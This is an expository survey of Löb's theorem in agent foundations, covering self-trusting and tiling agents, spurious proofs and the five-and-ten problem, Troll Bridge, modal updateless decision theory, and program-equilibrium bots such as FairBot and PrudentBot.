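The second test is the "AI suicide problem", in which an agent with a strict safety rule may shut itself down because it cannot prove that its own future actions will be safe. Waterfall agents avoid this only by rewriting themselves.

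| Design | Approves successors without end? | Avoids procrastination? | Can continue unmodified? | Can imitate an exact copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of weaker theories | No | Yes | No | No |
| Marcello's Waterfall | Yes | No | No | No |
| Consistency waterfall | Yes, for safety goals | Yes | No | No |
| Parametric polymorphism | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Yudkowsky argued that parametric polymorphism passes the suicide test only technically, since an agent using it trusts its future versions merely because they are in the future.

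### Changing what the agent may act on

An agent also has trouble trusting its past versions. Suppose an agent proves a difficult statement A, writes it in a notebook and reads it a week later. It can infer that it once proved A, but not that A is true.

One remedy is to let the agent act on □A whenever it may act on A, without ever deriving A. Weaver considers this rule and finds that it handles the notebook and the theorem-proving assistant, but leaves two difficulties:

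- The agent may prove "A or □A" without being able to prove A, □A, □□A or any longer formula of this kind. Intuitively, it should be able to act, since A should hold in either case.
- It may prove that every instance A(n) is provable without being able to prove that A(n) holds for every n. By the argument about proofs of 0 = 1 discussed earlier, no consistent theory with mechanically checkable axioms that includes PA is free of such gaps.

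Ignoring provability altogether when choosing actions does not work either. PA proves that if Con(PA) is provable, then PA is inconsistent. Without "is provable", this becomes the false claim that if PA is consistent, then PA is inconsistent.

Weaver instead adds a predicate W(φ), meaning that φ is *assertible*, that is, has a perfect rational justification. One axiom scheme is φ → W(φ). Others let W distribute over "and", "or" and "every". There is no axiom W(φ) → φ, and sentences containing W obey intuitionistic logic. The theory proves that all its own theorems are assertible, so it proves □φ → W(φ).

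This resolves both difficulties. W(A) follows from A and also from □A, so it follows from "A or □A". If every A(n) is provable, then every A(n) is assertible, and so is the general statement. The machine then treats W(A) as permission to act.

Weaver proves that the rule never permits action on a false arithmetical sentence, as long as the original theory is sound. The machine cannot prove that the rule is safe, and Weaver's proof relies on reasoning from outside its theory. That theory proves that its own consistency is assertible, but not that it is consistent.

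The workshop summary discusses a related proposal by Weaver, in which the agent acts on A with any number of boxes in front. This solves the notebook problem but not the imitation problem or the original obstacle. The agent can prove that its copy found a proof of safety with *some* number of boxes, but it needs to know which number.

### Reasoners instead of theories

The logician Raymond Smullyan treated such results as facts about people who reason about their own beliefs. In an essay on logicians who reason about themselves, he described a complete parallel between a logician who believes propositions and a system that proves them.

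Suppose that Bφ means "the reasoner believes φ" and that belief meets the three derivability conditions. The reasoner visits an island, in the style of Smullyan's puzzles, where each inhabitant either always tells the truth or always lies. An islander says, "You will never believe that I am truthful." If the reasoner also believes that their own beliefs are consistent, they can argue:

1. If I ever believed that the islander is truthful, I would believe that I believed it.
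2. I would also believe what the islander said, that I never believe it. My beliefs would then be inconsistent.
3. My beliefs are consistent, so I will never believe that the islander is truthful.
4. That is what the islander said, so the islander is truthful.

The reasoner now believes the islander, and the reasoner's beliefs are inconsistent. This result is the second incompleteness theorem applied to beliefs, with the islander's remark in the role of Gödel's sentence.

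Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, applies this parallel to the standard logics of knowledge and belief. The usual logic of belief, KD45, has counterparts of the derivability conditions, an axiom that beliefs are consistent, and an axiom that an agent who does not believe something believes that they don't believe it. If the language also contains self-referring sentences such as Löb's, the logic proves the internal version of Löb's theorem for belief. The consistency axiom then leads to a contradiction, just as a proof of Con(PA) would in PA. Ahrenbach says such a logic "crashes". The standard logics of knowledge, S4 and S5, also crash, because they contain the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true.

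These logics are consistent as usually formulated, because they have no self-referring sentences of this kind. Ahrenbach replies that people understand such sentences and that logicians already use self-reference when they define a fact as common knowledge if it holds and everyone knows that it is common knowledge. But that definition has a solution in every Kripke model, because "common knowledge" does not occur under a negation in it. Löb's sentence, "if I believe this, then φ", is not guaranteed to have one. The case for changing the logic therefore rests on the claim that agents can reason about sentences like Löb's.

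Ahrenbach proposes two logics that combine knowledge and belief and avoid the obstacle. They are called Reasonable and Supported Löb-Safe Epistemic Doxastic logic. He keeps the principle that knowledge is true, and thinks that dropping it would need a robust philosophical defence. A logic that keeps this principle must drop something else that Löb's proof uses. One candidate is positive introspection, the principle that agents who believe something believe that they believe it.

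Giving up positive introspection is enough for belief. The truth predicate of the theory FS has no counterpart of positive introspection, but it satisfies necessitation, respects modus ponens and is consistent. Giving up positive introspection is not enough for knowledge, because Montague's theorem shows, without using it, that a logic with unrestricted self-reference cannot have both necessitation and the principle that what is known is true.

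### Is the obstacle an artefact of formal logic?

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that the obstacle depends on a mistaken view of how logic relates to action. According to the paper, a claim that a theory is sound must include a semantic map, which specifies what the theory's sentences are about. The claim is part of how an agent applies its conclusions to the world, not part of the theory in which it derives them. An agent could then reason in a theory L and separately assume that what L proves is true.

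A commenter on *Escaping the Loebian Obstacle* replied that our attitudes towards an agent do not make it more capable, and asked what would change in the agent's design. If the agent does not use the separate assumption in its decisions, it still cannot approve its successor. If it does, it is in effect using a stronger theory, L plus the soundness of L, and can approve a successor that relies only on L. But a successor that also needs to approve agents like itself must make the same assumption. To approve that successor, the first agent would have to assume that the stronger theory is sound, which leads back to the chain of weaker theories.

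The proposal identifies a real difference between relying on a theory and proving it sound. Philosophers discuss whether someone who accepts a theory is implicitly committed to its soundness. Halbach's *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* (2026) begins from the fact that a consistent theory cannot express this commitment by proving its own soundness. People nevertheless rely on PA and believe it is sound. The objection lacks a rule by which an agent could use such a belief to approve agents that share it.

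Another version of the objection is that practical agents will reason with probabilities instead of proofs. Soares and Fallenstein reply in the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* that many of the obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics. For example, Christiano's probabilistic truth predicate leads to a probabilistic version of the procrastination paradox, according to the workshop summary. Later work on probabilistic reasoning gave better results.

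### Trust in future beliefs

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes it as a stock market. Each sentence φ has a price Pₙ(φ) on day n, and a slow process reveals more theorems over time. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time and risks a bounded amount can make unlimited profits.

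A logical inductor learns about its own prices. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states that if today's price of φ is inside the range from a to b by at least a small margin, the sentence "today's price of φ is between a and b" has a price close to 1. If today's price is outside the range by at least that margin, the sentence has a price close to 0. Both the margin and the error shrink to zero over time. For each day, there is also a sentence that is true exactly when its own price that day is below ½. These sentences do not cause a contradiction, and their prices on their respective days approach ½ over time.

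"Logical Induction" (2016) also proves a result about trust in future prices. Roughly, a logical inductor's current probability for φ, conditional on its price for φ being above p on some later day, is at least p. If it were lower, a trader could profit by buying a share today that pays out only if φ is true and φ's later price is above p, then selling the share on that later day.

The exact statement replaces the sharp condition "above p" with one that takes effect gradually just above p. This is necessary because a sentence like "my price on that day will be below p" is false whenever its price on that day is above p. The same kind of sentence made the probabilistic version of reflection fail for Christiano's system.

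This kind of trust is weaker than reflection. The theorem holds only in the limit, with no guarantee for any particular day. It also concerns probabilities, so it does not let the inductor treat its later conclusions as proved. The theorem does not make the inductor certain of reflection either. Another theorem in the 2016 paper implies that if PA is the underlying theory, only PA's theorems have prices that tend to 1. By Löb's theorem, the price of □φ → φ therefore tends to 1 only if PA proves φ. The inductor does become confident that PA has no proof of a contradiction below a certain length, even if that length grows extremely fast from day to day.

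### Tiling without proofs

These theorems are about beliefs, but a tiling agent also has to choose actions. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that maximise expected utility. It defines trust as follows: one agent trusts another if the first would not prefer to modify the second when given the chance. An agent tiles if it trusts its own later versions in this sense.

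Their agents use updateless decision theory, which chooses the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. In one version, the agent chooses its whole plan at once. If outcomes depend only on outward behaviour, it has no reason to modify itself, because some plan without self-modification produces the same behaviour. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single calculation settles every choice, which violates the Vingean principle.

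In the other version, the agent makes each choice separately. It knows that its later choices will follow the same decision rule, but not what they will be. Demski and colleagues prove, under several assumptions, that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. A self-modification forces a particular later action, and the agent expects to do at least as well by leaving that choice to its later self, which will pick the best action by the same standard.

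Two of the assumptions are especially strong. The first is that each self-modification changes only one later choice and triggers no further modifications. The second is that the agent either estimates the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew what it would choose, or overestimates it. Demski and colleagues compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and say it almost violates the Vingean principle.

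*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the second assumption. If the agent's estimate may fall short by up to ε, self-modification can look better than the alternatives by at most ε. The error does not grow during the proof, but it must shrink to zero as the agent learns. It must shrink uniformly because different self-modifications affect different later choices.

Logical induction is a natural source of such estimates, but it does not yet fit this decision theory. An updateless agent judges actions by its initial beliefs, and a logical inductor's initial beliefs can be almost arbitrary. A logical inductor also assigns prices to only finitely many sentences each day, and a sentence listing all that day's prices is too long to be among them. The agent therefore has no probability for its own complete state of belief, which it would need to plan for what it might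 come to believe. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified form of logical induction that supplies these probabilities. Demski and colleagues conjecture that it can support a more realistic tiling theorem if it meets some further conditions.

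## What happens when an agent proves things about its own choice?

An agent that builds a successor needs proofs about what the successor will do. If the agent knows its own source code, it can also prove things about its own actions. These proofs can lead it to a bad choice even when they are all valid.

### Choosing by proof

Let A be the action an agent takes and U the payoff it receives. Both are outputs of deterministic programs, and each program can refer to the other's source code and its own, by the same method as in the diagonal lemma. The agent looks for PA proofs of sentences of the form

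A = a → U = u,

In one model, an agent searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA) of sentences of the form "if I take action a, the payoff is u", and takes the action with the highest proved payoff. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) credits this model to Vladimir Slepnev, who proposed it in 2011 as a precise form of updateless decision theory (UDT). Because a search for a proof that does not exist would never end, the agent usually has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether PA proves a given sentence.

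To draw up a table of actions and payoffs for the agent, someone would first have to find any copies of the agent in the world. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, consider a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats the other's action as fixed will defect, since it then always gets 1 more by defecting. But PA can prove that the two actions are the same, and therefore that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1. The proof-based agent cooperates, even though it was not told that the other player was a copy.

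### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose the agent can take either $5 or $10, and its payoff is whatever it takes. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that follows this rule:

1. Look for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take 5 I get x, and if I take 10 I get y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If there is a proof with x greater than y, take 5.
3. Otherwise, take 10.

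Let φ be the sentence "if I take 5 I get 5, and if I take 10 I get 0". The agent takes the $5, although one would expect it to find no proof of φ and take the $10.

1. Suppose □φ. Then there is a proof with x greater than y, so the agent takes 5.
2. It gets 5, so the first half of φ is true.
3. It does not take 10, so the second half is an implication with a false antecedent, which is also true.
4. PA can carry out this argument by examining the two programs, so PA ⊢ □φ → φ.
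5. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ φ. The agent finds a proof of φ and takes 5.

The sentence "the agent takes 5", or f, is a version of Henkin's sentence. Since the agent never gets 0, "if I take 10 I get 0" is equivalent to f, and so is φ as a whole. The other sentences that would make the agent take 5 add nothing, so the agent's rule amounts to f ↔ □f. PA proves every sentence equivalent to its own provability, so it proves f.

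No step in the agent's reasoning is false. PA also proves "if I take 10 I get 10", which does not contradict "if I take 10 I get 0", because together they imply only that the agent does not take 10. The agent's mistake is to use a material implication, which is true whenever its antecedent is false, in place of a counterfactual about what *would* happen if it took the $10. The agent makes the antecedent false by acting on the implication.

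Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More thinking does not correct the error, because the proof is valid. Nor does experience, because the agent never takes the $10 and so never sees what happens. An agent that uses conditional probabilities has a related problem. If it is certain that it will not take the $10, its expected payoff given that it does is 0/0, which is undefined.

### Spurious proofs from a separate program

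Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs are a problem for updateless decision theory (UDT), and Slepnev gave a worked example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. The agent checks a proof supplied by another program and, if it validly proves that some action is best, takes that action. The other program searches for a proof of the sentence X, "action 1 yields 5, and any other action yields at most 5". If it finds one, the agent takes action 1, which makes X true. Peano arithmetic (PA) can therefore prove that if X is provable, then X is true. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves X, so the agent takes action 1 and gets 5 instead of 10.

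Checking the proof does not protect the agent, because the proof is valid. Slepnev concluded that valid arguments can make such an agent choose arbitrary actions.

The same thing can happen without a hostile program. In the simple five-and-ten problem, an agent that looks for short proofs first and compares the payoffs it has proved will take the $10, because the proofs that work out the actual payoffs are very short. If the world program runs a long calculation before paying out the 10, a proof of the actual payoff has to include that calculation. The spurious proof can skip it and stays about as short as before, so the agent may find it first. If the calculation ends in a payoff of 0 instead of 10, the spurious proof leads to the right action, but only by coincidence, since it ignores the calculation that makes the action right.

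### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov's remedy was to add a step, called the chicken rule or "playing chicken with the universe", before the search for payoffs. For each action a, the agent checks whether PA proves that the agent will not take a. If so, the agent immediately takes a.

If PA is sound, it never proves that the agent will not take some action, because the agent would then take that action and PA would have proved something false. So the agent never has to carry out the threat. In the five-and-ten problem, PA proves "if I take $10, I get $10". If it also proved "if I take $10, I get $0", it would prove that the agent does not take the $10, which a sound PA cannot do. It therefore proves only the correct payoffs, and the agent takes the $10.

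Benson-Tilsen finds this solution unsatisfying because the agent sabotages its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own program would keep the rule.

### The order of the search

Benson-Tilsen examined whether a suitable search order could make the rule unnecessary. In his model, the agent goes through each action's possible payoffs in a fixed order that it knows and records the first one it can prove for that action. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff.

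PA proves the true payoff of every action. If it also proves a false payoff for some action, it proves that the agent does not take that action. Every implication about that action is then a theorem, so the agent records whichever payoff it tries first. The recorded payoff is therefore either the true one or the first one tried.

Suppose the first payoff the agent tries is 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5. If PA proves that the agent does not take the $10, the agent records 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, so it takes the $5. Hence PA ⊢ □(A ≠ 10) → A ≠ 10, and by Löb's theorem the agent does not take the $10. Benson-Tilsen's general result implies that, if ties go to the $10, the agent takes the $5 exactly when 0 is the first payoff it tries for the $10 but not the first it tries for the $5.

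The safe order is to try the highest possible payoff first for every action. A proof that the agent will not take an action then makes that action look as good as possible, which has the same effect as the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen proved that no other order guarantees the best payoff if we know in advance only which actions and payoffs are possible. Under any other order, some possible payoff is higher than the lowest first-tried payoff. If another action really has that higher payoff, the agent will never take the action with the lowest first-tried payoff, however good it is.

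Soares and Fallenstein describe an algorithm that uses the safe order. It starts with the best outcome and checks, for each action in turn, whether PA proves that the action leads to that outcome. It takes the first action that passes. If none does, it moves on to the next-best outcome, and if no action passes for any outcome, it takes a default action.

This algorithm protects the agent only when the agent reasons about its own choice. Soares and Fallenstein apply it to another program, which always outputs Low. The actions High, Med and Low lead to payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. Since PA proves that the program does not output Med, it also proves "if the program outputs Med, the payoff is 3". If the algorithm checks Med before High, it wrongly identifies Med as the best action.

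### Modal updateless decision theory

In 2014, Slepnev restated this kind of agent in provability logic. Letters stand for sentences such as A = a and U = u, and a system of equations describes the agent and its world. If every letter in the agent's equations is inside a box, the fixed-point theorem gives a unique solution, which a program can compute.

Let t mean "the agent takes the $10". Suppose the agent looks for the best outcome first and considers the $5 before the $10. It starts by checking whether PA proves "if I take the $5, I get $10". The agent gets $10 exactly when t is true, so this sentence is equivalent to t. If PA proves t, the agent takes the $5. Otherwise it checks "if I take the $10, I get $10", which PA proves, and takes the $10. So t ↔ ¬□t, which is the equation for Gödel's sentence.

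| Agent | Equation | Solution | Takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for a proof that 5 pays more, otherwise takes 10 | f ↔ □f | ⊤ | $5 |
| Tries the best outcome first, checking the $5 before the $10 | t ↔ ¬□t | ¬□⊥ | $10 |
| Tries the best outcome first, checking the $10 before the $5 | t ↔ □(t → t) | ⊤ | $10 |

In the second row, the agent takes the $10 if and only if PA is consistent. PA is consistent but cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that the agent will take the $10. The chicken rule was designed to keep PA from proving what the agent will do.

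Modal UDT also has an optimality theorem. A decision problem is provably extensional if GL proves that the outcome depends only on the agent's action, not on how the agent chooses it. For every such problem with finitely many actions and outcomes, there is a true sentence S such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA + S instead of PA, achieves the best outcome any agent can.

To prove this, let S list the outcome each action actually leads to. PA + S then proves that the best action leads to its actual outcome, so the search stops there at the latest. If it stopped earlier, at a better outcome, the agent would have proved that some action leads to that outcome, and it would take that action. Since PA + S is sound, the agent would then get a better outcome than any its actions can bring about, which is impossible.

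Instead of S, which seems to give the agent the answer, we can add a more general axiom, the consistency statement ¬□ⁿ⊥. S is a true modal formula without letters, so it is true at every world from some rank n upwards. ¬□ⁿ⊥ is true at exactly those worlds, so it implies S. The required n depends on the problem.

No single version of modal UDT is optimal for every extensional problem, meaning every problem in which the outcome depends only on the agent's action. For any modal decision theory, one can construct an extensional problem that gives the best outcome only to agents that act differently from how the theory would choose on that problem. An agent that follows the theory gets the second-best outcome, while a simple agent that always takes another action gets the best one.

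Another weakness comes from searching for proofs in stages. The agent reaches a later search only if the earlier ones failed, so the theory used in those searches must be consistent, since an inconsistent theory proves everything. But the agent cannot use this fact in the later search if it is still using the same theory. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* describes an "escalating" version in which each search strengthens the previous theory by adding the axiom that the previous theory is consistent.

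### Troll Bridge

The main challenge to these repairs is a decision problem that Sam Eisenstat devised and Abram Demski presented as a story in *Troll Bridge* (2019). An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason, which here means that PA, the agent's own logic, is inconsistent. The agent's utility is 10 if it crosses safely, −10 if it is blown up, and 0 if it wades through the stream instead.

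The agent uses the safe search order, checks crossing first and wades by default. Since wading always yields 0, it crosses exactly when PA proves that crossing yields 10. Let B be the sentence "if I cross, I get −10".

1. Suppose that PA proves B, and that the agent crosses.
2. Since the agent crosses, PA proves that crossing pays 10. It also proves B, so it proves that the agent does not cross.
3. PA can verify that it has a proof that crossing pays 10, and that the agent crosses if such a proof exists. So PA also proves that the agent crosses, and is inconsistent.
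4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. Steps 2 to 4 derive a payoff of −10 from the assumption that the agent crosses, so B follows from □B alone.
6. PA can carry out this argument, so PA ⊢ □B → B. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ B.

The agent concludes that crossing the bridge would lead to an explosion, so it wades through the stream instead. PA is consistent, so the troll would not have blown up the bridge.

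In Demski's original wording, the agent assumes that it crosses and applies Löb's theorem before discharging that assumption. A commenter objected that the false proof that 2 = 1 relies on the same mistake. The objection is correct about the wording, but the steps above discharge both assumptions before using the theorem.

GL gives the same result. If c means "the agent crosses", then c ↔ □(c → ¬□⊥). This has the form of Payor's sentence, p ↔ □(p → q), whose solution is □q. Substituting ¬□⊥ for q gives □¬□⊥, which is equivalent to □⊥ by the second incompleteness theorem. PA therefore proves that the agent crosses if and only if PA is inconsistent.

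The optimality theorem applies to this version of the problem because the payoff depends only on the action and on whether PA is consistent. An agent that searches for proofs in PA + Con(PA) proves that crossing is safe, and crosses. But if the troll tests the consistency of PA + Con(PA) instead, the same argument shows that this agent doesn't cross. In general, an agent won't cross if the troll tests the consistency of the theory the agent uses.

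Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a version without the troll. It is a counterexample to another possible repair, which treats the consequence with the shorter proof as the real one. If the agent searches only for proofs up to length n, PA can prove in about log n steps that the risky action does not pay off. PA also proves that the action does pay off, but only with a proof longer than n, so the shorter proof supports the less plausible consequence.

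### Is refusing to cross a mistake?

Demski accepts that the proof-based agent stays off the bridge, because it acts only on proofs and cannot prove that its logic is consistent. But he finds it unreasonable for the agent to be certain that the bridge *would* blow up, as if crossing could make PA inconsistent.

One commenter defended the agent's reasoning. The commenter argued that the agent would cross only if it had proved that crossing was safe, and hence that its own logic was consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove that, so the agent should not cross. Demski replied with an example from chess. A player sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves, but rejects it, reasoning that only bad players put their queen in danger and that a bad player would bungle the remaining moves. Demski later conceded that a move can be a reasonable sign of poor play to come. The reasoning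 is circular when a move looks bad only because the player expects to play badly after making it.

According to Eisenstat, the problem is that the proof reasons backwards, from the action to the proof search that caused it. An observer who sees the agent step onto the bridge can validly reason this way to explain why it did. But predicting an action's effects in a causal model requires first cutting the action's links to its own causes, and nobody had a satisfactory way to do the same for logical facts. Demski compares the agent to evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what one would expect to happen on learning that it had been taken.

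Supporters of proof-based decision theory can accept the agent's conclusion, and some told Demski that the agent really controls whether PA is consistent in this problem. Demski considers this the crux of the dispute, because the example counts against their theory only if that view is unreasonable.

### Agents that weigh risks

The case against refusing to cross is stronger for an agent that uses probabilities, because it could accept a small risk that its logic is inconsistent. Demski considers an agent that gives probability 0 to anything its logic refutes. If it gives probability 0 to crossing, it crosses, which is a form of the chicken rule. Likewise, if it gives probability 0 to not crossing, it does not cross. Otherwise it maximises expected payoff, and does not cross if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

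Suppose the agent crosses even though its logic proves that crossing has a payoff of −10. It cannot have crossed for the expected payoff, so it must have crossed because of the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge. Löb's theorem then yields a proof that crossing has a payoff of −10, so the agent refuses to cross. Here the refusal itself looks like a mistake. The agent would refuse even if the explosion lowered the payoff by only 0.000001 and it thought its logic almost certainly consistent, because the proof makes it treat the explosion as certain.

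Several ways out have been suggested, and each has a cost.

- **More uncertainty.** An agent might simply cross because it thinks the odds are good. Demski replies that it will become certain of the explosion once it finds the proof. He reports, without giving the details, that an agent using logical induction may cross safely for a long time and then stop. Uncertainty about hardware does not guarantee sensible counterfactuals either. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent always turns left because it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and it expects a damaged agent to do badly.
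- **Random exploration.** An agent that occasionally acts at random can learn what its other actions do. But a troll can count random crossing as a bad reason, and exploration can mislead even without trolls. Demski and Garrabrant describe an applicant for a job as a security guard whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. One random, unpredictable theft might go unpunished, while a policy of stealing would cost the applicant the job.
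- **Stopping early.** A commenter proposed that the agent stop thinking before it finds the harmful proof. Demski answered that the proof is short, whereas an agent needs time to reach sensible beliefs about anything, so it is hard to say when it should stop.
- **Dropping the chicken rule.** All of Demski's examples depend on some version of the rule, but without it ordinary spurious proofs return, and these are much more common.

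Demski prefers agents that learn counterfactuals from experience instead of deducing them. An agent that had often crossed similar bridges safely could expect to cross this one safely, even if its logic implied otherwise. The commenter objected that such an agent ignores conclusive evidence. Demski accepts that the agent's expectations can conflict with what is provable, and thinks any solution must allow this because an agent whose expectations always follow provable implications will refuse to cross.

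## Can programs cooperate by proving things about each other?

Löb's theorem stops a proof-based agent from crossing a safe bridge, but it can also help two agents avoid a bad outcome. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, discussed earlier as a game between two identical programs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses the following payoffs, with yours first.

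| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| You defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

As before, defecting always pays 1 more, so both players defect and get 1 each instead of 3.

Now suppose that each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's source code before choosing an action. The programs play only once, so they cannot reward or punish each other later, but each program's action can depend on the other's code. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

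### Cooperating with an exact copy

In the 1980s, Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate, and neither player gains by switching to a different program, because the remaining copy would defect and the player who switched would get at most 1. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can also sustain, in other games, any achievable payoffs that give each player at least as much as the others could hold them down to.

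In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call this program CliqueBot and compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out that if someone from another community writes a slightly different version, the two versions defect against each other.

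A better program would respond to what its opponent does, however the opponent's code is written. It could run the opponent's code and copy the result, but two programs that did this would simulate each other forever.

### FairBot

FairBot instead searches for a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates with FairBot, and it cooperates if and only if such a proof exists. We give it a halting oracle so that it can search proofs of every length.

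Let f mean "FairBot cooperates with its copy". PA proves f ↔ □f from the program's definition. This makes f a Henkin sentence, so PA proves f by Löb's theorem. Both copies find the proof and cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished draft.

CliqueBot also cooperates with a copy of itself, so the more important case is two versions of FairBot with different code. Let a mean that the first cooperates with the second, and b that the second cooperates with the first.

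1. PA proves □b → a and □a → b, from the definitions of the two programs.
2. If a ∧ b is provable, then so are a and b separately. So PA proves □(a ∧ b) → (□a ∧ □b).
3. Hence PA proves □(a ∧ b) → (a ∧ b).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves a ∧ b.

The programs can cooperate while using different theories if each theory proves everything PA does and PA can verify this. Barasz and colleagues note that a FairBot using PA + Con(PA) cooperates with one using PA + ¬Con(PA), although the two theories contradict each other.

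### Why there is no endless regress

One might expect FairBot to defect against its copy, because the first program would have to prove that the second proves that the first proves, and so on, and no finite proof could contain this endless chain. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes this reasoning.

But FairBot does not have to retrace its opponent's search. PA only has to prove that the programs will cooperate if a proof of their cooperation exists. By Löb's theorem, PA then also proves that they cooperate.

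Mutual defection can look as self-consistent as mutual cooperation. The post *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* describes a "circle of suspicion" in which each player defects because the other might. We can use Kripke models to show that FairBot cooperates instead. If FairBot defects at some world, then □f is false there, so that world sees another where FairBot defects, which sees a third, and so on. Models of GL have no infinite chains, so we eventually reach a world that sees no others. □f is true at that world, so FairBot cooperates there, which contradicts the assumption that it defects at every world in the chain.

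Two copies of FairBot cooperate because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. The opposite program defects if and only if PA proves that its opponent defects. If d means that this program defects against its copy, then d ↔ □d, and PA proves d, so the two copies defect even though the program seems more generous than FairBot.

### Modal agents

Barasz and colleagues define a whole class of programs whose actions depend only on what is provable about their opponents. X is a *modal agent* if there are a modal formula φ, with every letter inside a box, and a fixed list of simpler modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ, such that for every opponent Z, PA proves

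X cooperates with Z ↔ φ(z, z₁, …, zₙ).

Here z means that Z cooperates with X, and zᵢ means that Z cooperates with Yᵢ. The definition of a rank 0 agent refers only to how its opponent treats that agent, while the definition of a higher-rank agent may also refer to how its opponent treats agents of lower rank.

FairBot has rank 0, and its formula is □z. CooperateBot, which always cooperates, has the formula ⊤, and DefectBot, which always defects, has the formula ⊥. A match between two modal agents is a pair of equations that has exactly one solution by the fixed-point theorem. The outcome therefore depends only on the agents' formulas, not on other details of their code. Modal agents also treat two opponents alike if PA proves that they behave alike towards everyone. CliqueBot does not, so it is not a modal agent.

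Working up the chain of worlds, as for other self-referring sentences, gives these results for FairBot:

| World | Against itself: f ↔ □f | Against DefectBot: f ↔ □⊥ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperates | cooperates |
| 1 | cooperates | defects |
| 2 | cooperates | defects |

The values do not change at higher worlds, so FairBot really cooperates with itself and defects against DefectBot. World 0 represents the case where PA is inconsistent. FairBot would then find a proof of every statement, including "DefectBot cooperates".

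### Why FairBot needs a sound theory

An agent is *unexploitable* if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it. Since PA is sound, the opponent then does cooperate, so FairBot is unexploitable and never gets the payoff of 0.

The theory's consistency alone would not be enough. Suppose a version of FairBot uses PA + ¬Con(PA), which is consistent but not sound, and its opponent cooperates if and only if PA proves a contradiction. PA proves no contradiction, so the opponent defects. But the unsound theory has as an axiom that PA does prove a contradiction, so it proves that the opponent cooperates, and FairBot therefore cooperates and gets 0.

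PA cannot in general prove that FairBot is unexploitable. Let x mean that a given opponent cooperates with FairBot. "If FairBot cooperates, so does the opponent" is equivalent to □x → x (if PA proves x, then x is true), which PA proves only if it proves x. Anyone who submits FairBot therefore has to trust PA on grounds that PA cannot prove.

### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 3, although it would have got 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a defect, because many things in the world act like CooperateBot but are owed nothing in return. They give the facetious example of someone with a cold deciding whether to stay at home. The virus could have mutated to make the person sicker but did not, and nobody would go out and infect their friends for that reason.

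PrudentBot adds a second test. It cooperates with X if and only if

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot, and
- PA + Con(PA) proves that X defects against DefectBot.

The second test excludes opponents that cooperate unconditionally. It uses the stronger theory PA + Con(PA) because PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects if and only if its search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates fails, and that search fails if and only if PA is consistent. "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is therefore equivalent to Con(PA), which is an axiom of the stronger theory.

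PrudentBot's cooperation with DefectBot is also equivalent to □⊥, so PA + Con(PA) proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. PA can verify these short proofs, so only the first test remains when PrudentBot plays FairBot or another PrudentBot.

| PrudentBot's opponent | First test | Second test | PrudentBot cooperates if and only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | □⊥ | passes | □⊥, so it defects |
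| CooperateBot | passes | □□⊥ | □□⊥, so it defects |
| FairBot | □(FairBot cooperates) | passes | ⊤, so it cooperates |
| PrudentBot | □(PrudentBot cooperates) | passes | ⊤, so it cooperates |

The last two rows follow from Löb's theorem, by the same argument as for two FairBots. In the second row, □□⊥ means that PA + Con(PA) is inconsistent. Like FairBot, PrudentBot is unexploitable because PA is sound.

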